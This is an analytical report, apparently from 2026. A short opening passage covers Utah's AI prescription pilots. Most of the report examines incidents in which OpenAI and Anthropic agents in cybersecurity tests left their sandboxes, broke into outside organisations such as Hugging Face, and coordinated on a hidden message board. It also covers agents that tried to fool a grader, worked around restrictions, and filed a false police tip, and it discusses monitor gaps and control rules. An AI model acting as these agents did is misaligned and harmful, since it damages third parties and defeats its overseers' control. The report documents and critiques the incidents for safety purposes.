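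Physicians are also concerned about who is responsible for a mistake. The AI office says that every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name and that licensing standards still apply in full. Yet in Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who only lends their name to the AI's renewals and never deals with the patient. Patients can still sue, but Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, as saying that courts haven't yet worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs.

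The case for the pilots rests on access and cost. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. The state says that renewals make up about 80 percent of medication activity and that delays cause many missed doses. Margaret Busse, who heads the commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped AI could lower costs in low-risk parts of medicine. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, which could matter to someone who would otherwise wait weeks for a dermatologist or go untreated.

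Delays in getting medication also harm patients, and a trial that counts only the AI's mistakes would miss strokes that happen because a patient ran out of blood pressure pills. Doctronic's monthly agreement rates don't measure this harm, but the state could do so by comparing missed doses and hospital visits among similar patients with and without the service.

The argument for less review is strongest for Nolla's creams. Most errors would cause irritation that clears up when the patient stops using the cream, and a daily review would catch many of them early. Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Reviewers who check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month might see a wrong decision weeks after the patient bled, or might never see it. The AI office says it demands more evidence where harm is greater and harder to undo.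 By that rule, blood thinners should need far more than the 250 prescriptions now required for any group of drugs to move to the second stage.

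## The missed warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had seen similar activity more than six weeks earlier, but the tests continued.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

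On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, published their own review. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings came before that week, so the detailed account of them comes from OpenAI.

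### Warnings in May, June and July

In May, agents in some training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told, or whether it could have stopped a training run. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or understand why the messages mattered.

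On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons or say who made the final decision.

The responders may have thought the alert was normal for this kind of test, since an agent assigned to look for security flaws will set off security alarms. But the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not the test's target. The agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before, and the responders apparently didn't discover this. The responders knew about the message board, but their leaders still didn't know about it eight days later.

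The agents then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They opened a security incident, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours after the incident opened, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart.

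The responders fixed the weakness they had found, and the rebuild also erased the message board. This would have been a reasonable response to an isolated fault in one service. From the May observation, they would have learned that agents in other runs had also been getting outside access, and that closing one route might not be enough. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

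OpenAI finally found the agents after a security alert on 19 July. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but agents keep working through weekends. Whoever is on call at those times therefore needs the authority to stop a run without waiting for a manager.

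### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but says the company doesn't know which model powered them. Hugging Face was using an AI model to sort through its security data, and a combination of signals pointed to the break-in. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

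The investigators first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own hardware. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it. Running the model on their own hardware also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from being sent to an outside provider.

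Hugging Face also had to improve its escalation after the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It doesn't say how long the first signal took to reach someone in July.

Hugging Face had an easier judgement to make. Strangers running commands on its servers were intruders whatever their purpose, while OpenAI's staff had to tell whether an attack was part of the test. This difference helps explain the decision on 27 June, but not the eight days between the first entry into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's next alert, because nobody was making a judgement during that time.

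Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Time limits and the authority to stop a run

OpenAI's new rules are meant to shorten each of these delays. The company is extending its monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

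| Delay in 2026 | Actual length | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| From the team's observation in May to a security incident | 40 days | A set route for escalating what employees notice |
| From the June alert to shutting down the affected service | 8 days | Pause a severe case within 30 minutes unless it is a false positive |
| From the first entry into Hugging Face's systems to OpenAI's next alert | 8 days | Wider monitoring, with notification within 30 minutes of detection |
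| From the alert of 19 July to the first attempts to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Pause within 30 minutes of a severe page unless it is a false positive |

The 19 July alert is the strongest argument for a time limit. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. If staff had received the alert within 30 minutes and paused the runs within another 30, they would have stopped the agents by about 13:03. That would have been before 14:43, when the agents were reading 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

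A time limit would have helped less with the eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, because the 30 minutes start only when a monitor detects something. Shortening that delay requires better detection.

In June, the tool correctly detected suspicious activity and the responders correctly identified its source. Under the new rule, they should have paused the run, but only if someone had rated the alert as severe. A responder who thinks "this is only the hacking test" could still treat the alert as explained and let the run continue. OpenAI is therefore developing severity levels based on what an agent does. Its examples of behaviour that may require escalation include trying to get around a boundary and coordinating with agents in other runs without permission. Agents had done both by 27 June. If the people on call must follow these levels, the levels could matter more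 than the number of minutes.

OpenAI also promises to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart, but it hasn't published the names or roles. The authority to restart deserves as much attention as the authority to stop, because the breach followed a restart that came two days after staff found a serious compromise. The American government's October guidance, described earlier, advises operators to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes. OpenAI now reviews each type of work separately before allowing it to restart.

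People with the authority to stop a run also need a quick way to do it. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. It is building tools that can halt runs across the company by workload, type of agent or evaluation. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

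These rules could take a lot of staff time if the monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose it checks 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly rates one in 10,000 as severe. Responders would receive ten false pages a day and spend up to five hours on them. At one in 1,000, they would receive 100 and need up to 50 hours. The company would then have to hire more people, pause a lot of harmless research or accept hurried decisions. Approval fatigue among users of coding agents suggests that hurried decisions are likely. OpenAI hasn't published its false-alarm rate.

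### Whether current monitoring would have raised the alarm

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. The monitors read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons through a task. At the time, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not the evaluations involved in the incident, for which it had also switched off other safeguards.

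The agents gave warning signs. They regained internet access about three days before they first obtained information from Hugging Face's servers, and they often wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Some agents tried to alter their records to deceive the test's automated grader, but OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its monitors read.

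The claim is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the next incident. After July, OpenAI improved the monitor used in its investigation to recognise this kind of behaviour more often. If the deployed system includes those improvements, then OpenAI tested it partly on the events that had informed them. OpenAI doesn't say which action would have triggered the page, or how the same system performs on incidents it has never seen. An outsider would need the July logs, a large sample of ordinary runs and a copy of the monitor to check its detections and false alarms.

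Alerting staff also doesn't guarantee that they will pause a run. OpenAI's security tool alerted staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. The claim suggests that monitoring would have given people another chance to act. Whether they would have taken it depends on the severity levels and decision rights, which OpenAI was still working out in August.

In October 2026, an outside review by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring after three weeks of stress-testing, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

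The two findings are compatible. OpenAI found little evidence that the July agents were trying to hide from human reviewers, so a monitor with gaps could still have caught them. An agent trying to avoid detection would be harder to catch. In another October post, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. The theft of the sensor credentials supports that argument.

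### The hundredfold difference in the harness

After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI also says that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) that customers get, compared with the shorter, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models.

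Incidents almost never provide a comparison like this one, which measures whether an agent stays within its limits rather than whether it succeeds at a task. If the result holds up, a model that is dangerous in a bare test setting may rarely misbehave in a product, and judging it by the July incident alone would be misleading.

However, the technical report doesn't make clear exactly what OpenAI compared. In one passage, OpenAI attributes the effect to the ChatGPT harness. In another, it calls the experiments preliminary, attributes the effect to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, and reports a drop to less than one percent of the baseline. The passages may describe two experiments or the same one. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. "Can drop" could refer to the best of several results.

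OpenAI doesn't identify the model it tested either. It stopped running the main research model on 25 July, so the later evaluation may have used a different one. The research model was trained to be unusually persistent, so a prompt that restrains GPT-5.6 Sol might be less effective on it.

The number of runs is also missing, and a ratio this large takes many runs to support. Suppose 10 percent of runs compromised outside infrastructure with the generic prompt, and none did in 100 runs with the production harness. The true rate with the harness could still be as high as 3 percent, by the calculation used for Nolla's first 100 patients, and that would be only about a threefold drop. Supporting a hundredfold drop, from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, would take about 3,000 runs without a compromise.

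Even a real hundredfold drop might not prevent an incident like this one. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such an attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be 70 percent. The July agents weren't independent, because a discovery by one became available to hundreds of others. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore understate the risk when agents can communicate.

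OpenAI could easily publish the baseline rate, the number of runs and the model's name, none of which would help an attacker. It could also report how the production harness affected ExploitGym scores. If agents stayed within bounds only because they attempted less of the test, the harness would be little use for measuring their full ability.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse hacking tasks, since its hacking ability can't be measured if it refuses. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, because the score doesn't change unless someone stops the run. It may not apply to a prompt that limits the agent to the intended target either. OpenAI tested the automatic reviewer available to Codex users on runs from the incident, and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Outsiders don't know how many runs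 OpenAI tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged.

### Incident response or alignment

Security specialists have mostly blamed OpenAI's response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security company, as saying that OpenAI knew its agents were attacking the shared service but failed to add monitoring that would catch another attempt. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence". Another faculty member, Jessica Hebenstreit, credits OpenAI for publishing the postmortem but thinks it makes the company look worse, and objects that it gives other defenders little practical advice.

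Williams's criticism is strongest for the two days after 5 July. By then the responders had found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and they could expect the same kind of agent to return to it. The agents got out again through a previously unknown flaw, so fixing the old one couldn't have stopped them, but watching the rebuilt service closely might have. Whether the responders were negligent is harder to judge without knowing what each of them saw and requested.

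OpenAI accepts part of this. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the post published the same day says they "should" have. Only "should" amounts to an admission that staff ought to have acted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation.

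OpenAI also argues that the models themselves were misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than what people wanted. It identifies four patterns: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

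METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task before they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it appear that they had solved the tasks properly. OpenAI adds that its scorer never checked whether they had, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

Some agents refused to join in, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO", as though that agent had the authority to approve it. Forged board minutes similarly persuaded the newsroom's shop agents to give everything away. Better training could plausibly have made more agents refuse, so the model's behaviour was a cause alongside the missing controls.

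The two explanations also overlap in time, because OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that this behaviour became more common during a run that contributed to the model. Stopping and repairing those runs in May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model as well as an earlier investigation. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed, and measuring its effect would require a second training run without those rewards.

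The evidence for the failure of response is firmer. If OpenAI had paused the cybersecurity tests from 27 June until it understood the message board, the agents in those tests couldn't have entered Hugging Face in July. It is less certain that a better-aligned model would not have broken in. GPT-5.6 Sol took part under the same reduced safeguards, but we can't compare how often the two models misbehaved without knowing how many runs each had.

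IANS's faculty recommend deciding in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, and comparing logs across runs. Both recommendations suit this case, because a note from a single agent looks like a curiosity, and the pattern becomes obvious only when someone reads the notes from many runs together.

### Access for outside assessors

Outside researchers cannot test either of OpenAI's claims from its published reports, and METR has pressed for the access they would need. In July, METR called for systematic investigations whenever agents cause a serious incident, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments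 or faked results.

In October, METR went on to propose outside assessors as a way to keep the public better informed about loss-of-control risks, where people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system. An investigation after an incident can explain what went wrong, but assessors who already have access could examine a company's claims before anything happens.

Anthropic, which has had incidents of its own in model tests, began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety information public because some is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. The evaluators see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

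With this kind of access at OpenAI, assessors could rerun the harness comparison on a named model enough times to measure a rare event. They could also replay the July logs through the monitor and check how it handles other incidents. Access to the main research model would be harder to arrange, because OpenAI has locked it away and running it again carries some risk. The model could be run in a more strongly isolated environment, with a person ready to stop it.

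Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make structured claims about safety that anyone could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk. An assessor who sees everything but publishes only a verdict would ask the public to trust another opaque judgement. This is a good reason to publish the underlying numbers wherever possible, and the hundredfold claim would be an easy place to start. Somebody outside the company would still need access to check that the numbers are right.

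Assessors also need to be independent. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money. But it acknowledges that the companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company that disliked a report could offer less of either next time. It would reduce that pressure to agree on access in advance and let assessors publish without the company's approval, except for narrow security redactions.

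OpenAI has become more open since the summer. In September, it introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). In November, the research organisation Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to study how well the company's internal evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and cheating (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

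That work concerns the models. To understand the missed warnings, an assessor would also need the messages the May team sent, the record of the 27 June alert, the approval for the 7 July restart, and interviews with the people who were on call.

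## Unclear limits and late detection in Anthropic's model tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records for similar break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In three cases, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

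The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, ran the environments. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, so the model had internet access even though Anthropic had told it in the prompt that it did not. The prompt set no limits on where the model could search.

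### Three months before anyone looked

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company after losing contact with its assigned target. All three models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

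| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |
| The three cases announced in July | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Between 18 July and 7 October | 7 October |

Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified the three cases the next. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except for one it still hadn't reached by 30 July. The other two hadn't detected the intrusions, so until Anthropic told them, they had no reason to change stolen passwords or check their records.

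Almost all of the delay came before the review, so a promise to notify people promptly after a discovery would not have shortened it. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since Anthropic had generally waited until tests finished to run automated reviews, and had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts.

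Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. The answers would show whether there was a warning that someone missed, as happened at OpenAI. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until late July, but the logs could have recorded the traffic without anyone reading them.

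The July search also missed the January break-in because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute each, a person would need more than 75 working years to review them. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as severe, but it depended on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

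### The rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out the rules for every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says it follows them too. It expects more trouble in cybersecurity tests than elsewhere because they favour models that persist and try unusual routes, and because testers may run the tests thousands of times.

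**Isolation.** By default, tests should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. In the July cases, the environment's configuration was essentially the only barrier, and both companies wrongly assumed it was correct. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. This second check is needed because OpenAI's agents left a sandbox through an unknown flaw that a review of the settings would not have found.

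The tester should confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it and may leave the permitted area. Two of the four break-ins followed this pattern. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable.

Both tasks might have passed a check before the start, because each became impossible later. The early Opus 4.6 detected this and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into an outside organisation's system, a break-in that a working exit might have prevented.

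Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, provides some evidence that permission to end an impossible task works best if the agent knows about it from the start. Researchers reran the research model from points in its transcript, with added instructions that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. From a later point, when it was already considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. The August rules should require developers to give agents this permission, but currently do not.

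Every prompt should state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If a prompt says the model has no internet access and this is false, the model has a reason to treat the real internet as part of a simulation. An instruction not to access the internet remains correct even if someone leaves the connection open.

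However, instructions can lose their effect during a long run. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions, after inserting a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when this was the latest message, 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns followed the message, and never when the message was absent.

The original run had 1,881 actions, so a scope statement in the opening prompt would soon have been far back in the model's context. The experiment tested reminders rather than opening prompts, and the model might follow an instruction more reliably if it had it from the start. A harness could also repeat the scope before every network request. Even so, 90 percent compliance is too low to protect other people's computers from a hacking test, so the written scope can only supplement the sandbox.

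A monitor should read the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic while the test runs. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Reviewing transcripts afterwards can identify victims only when it is too late to protect them. The monitor also needs a description of the scope, because hacking the assigned target is the purpose of the test. Anthropic's version blocks the action before it takes effect, whereas OpenAI's new rule gives staff up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

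A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But in the research model's case, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. A tester could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and stop the test if either run flags a problem. This would cause more false alarms, but these do little harm in a test because the tester can run it again.

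Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It designed them after the incidents, so the result is little evidence of how well they would work in unfamiliar cases. The same limit applies to OpenAI's claim about its improved monitoring.

### From operational error to the models' judgement

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the harness and the way the tests were run, and put less weight on misalignment in the models. The models had received false information about the internet, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest model, the research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

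A case in Britain was harder to explain this way because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

By 31 August, Anthropic had attributed its own incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, conceding that it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

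The evidence for bias comes from a test in which researchers showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

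Mythos 5 showed recklessness when the researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more obviously real. When it was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent without the edits. Its actions hardly changed, and it still went outside its permitted area in about 45 percent of reruns. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from releasing the software by its original route, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

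The July example, which had given Anthropic some optimism, also looked less encouraging after further testing. When researchers reran the research model from the point where it had stopped its attack, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts. It might have stopped later in the other attempts, but the original result may have been luck.

These experiments have limits. The researchers edited parts of long transcripts that already contained harmful behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to continue it. Other AI models graded many of the results, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. The revised explanation is more credible because it is worse for the company, which sells these models and could have kept blaming a configuration error.

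Both parts of the explanation can be true. If the tests had been sealed as intended, the break-ins would not have happened, whichever model Anthropic used. But the open connection didn't force the model to attack, and a more careful model could have stopped when it found that its target was real.

Some of the model's poor judgement also goes back to a decision by Anthropic's staff, who had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's early training included tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks were making the model lazy. The other version was trained without them, and was also trained not to ask unnecessary questions. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

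### One scenario, eight models

To compare models, Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malware or breaking into an outside system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
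|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The tests kept the scenario broadly the same while changing the model, a comparison that real incidents seldom allow, and the rate ranged from 12 to 82 percent. A gap that large is good evidence that the choice of model matters. The difference of two percentage points between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to mean anything, since it would be only three runs in 150.

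The test can't show what effect scale has, because the models also differ in their training data, training tasks and alignment training, and Anthropic doesn't give their sizes. Capability doesn't explain the pattern either. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model in the group, yet it acted harmfully less than half as often as Mythos 5. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so even less often.

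A separate experiment suggests that training tasks can change this behaviour without any change in model size. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a broader set of tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data and tasks, then test them all in the same scenario.

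The percentages aren't estimates of how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an AI auditor ran the scenario and actively tried to bring out bad behaviour. Using an auditor also meant that no two models faced exactly the same sequence of events. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. A model that is better at spotting simulations could therefore do worse on this test without being more dangerous on the real internet. But Anthropic can't dismiss the results on that basis, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification in July's incident, when it was wrong.

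The ranking changes with the scenario too. A second test gave the models coding tasks they couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's commentary calls Mythos 5 the most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70 percent. A deployer choosing a model would need results from situations similar to its own.

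### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its review, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Haiku filled in a form there to indicate that it might have information about a case.

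The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. In a statement, they reminded technology companies that "unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) emphasises their complaint that Anthropic hadn't informed them for months.

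Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House.

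Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. This is a reasonable description of what happened, but in Philadelphia a spam filter outside Anthropic's control limited the damage. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent almost twelve weeks investigating it before learning that it came from a test.

The delay also raises a question about how Anthropic searches for incidents. Its scan of 481 million transcripts took place after the tip and found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. Either the scan didn't include this run, or the tip fell below Anthropic's severity threshold for reporting. That threshold may be suitable for finding security breaches, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to notify, because the police need to know immediately about a false statement made to them, even if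 it hardly counts as a breach.

Anthropic has since stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### Actions that nobody thought to forbid

Fortune's account describes Haiku's task but not the restrictions in its instructions. If a tester sends an agent to random websites and forbids only purchases, logins and comments, the agent could follow those instructions exactly and still send a false tip to the police through an online form.

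The tester could add "do not submit forms", but the next page might offer a live chat with a crisis counsellor or a button that calls out a repair crew. Nobody can list every such action in advance, particularly when a program will choose the pages at random. A broader ban might stop the agent from doing harmless tasks, since searching for a product on many sites also means filling in a form.

A list is also less effective against an agent that looks for ways around it. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report was persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. If a rule closes one route, such an agent may try another. The Philadelphia tip doesn't seem to be a case of persistence, since the agent's task was to perform actions on web pages and nothing appears to have blocked it. Better training against persistence might not have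 prevented the tip.

It would be safer to define the limits by an action's effects. Unless the instructions specifically allow it, an agent in a test should not change anything outside the test or contact anyone. Its defaults might look like this:

| Action that the instructions don't mention | Default in a test |
|---|---|
| Reading a public page | Allow |
| Using the search box on an approved site | Allow |
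| Sending a form, message or order | Block |
| Opening data that requires a login or payment | Block |
| Continuing after the task has become impossible | End the run and report why |

Singapore's framework similarly recommends that deployers deny any action that no policy covers. The results from Opus 4.7 show why the absence of a rule shouldn't count as permission. In answer to follow-up questions, the model said 89 percent of the time that its target was a real company, but also said 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to access it. It reasoned that the company's name matched and that it could reach the site from the test network. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that it had no permission.

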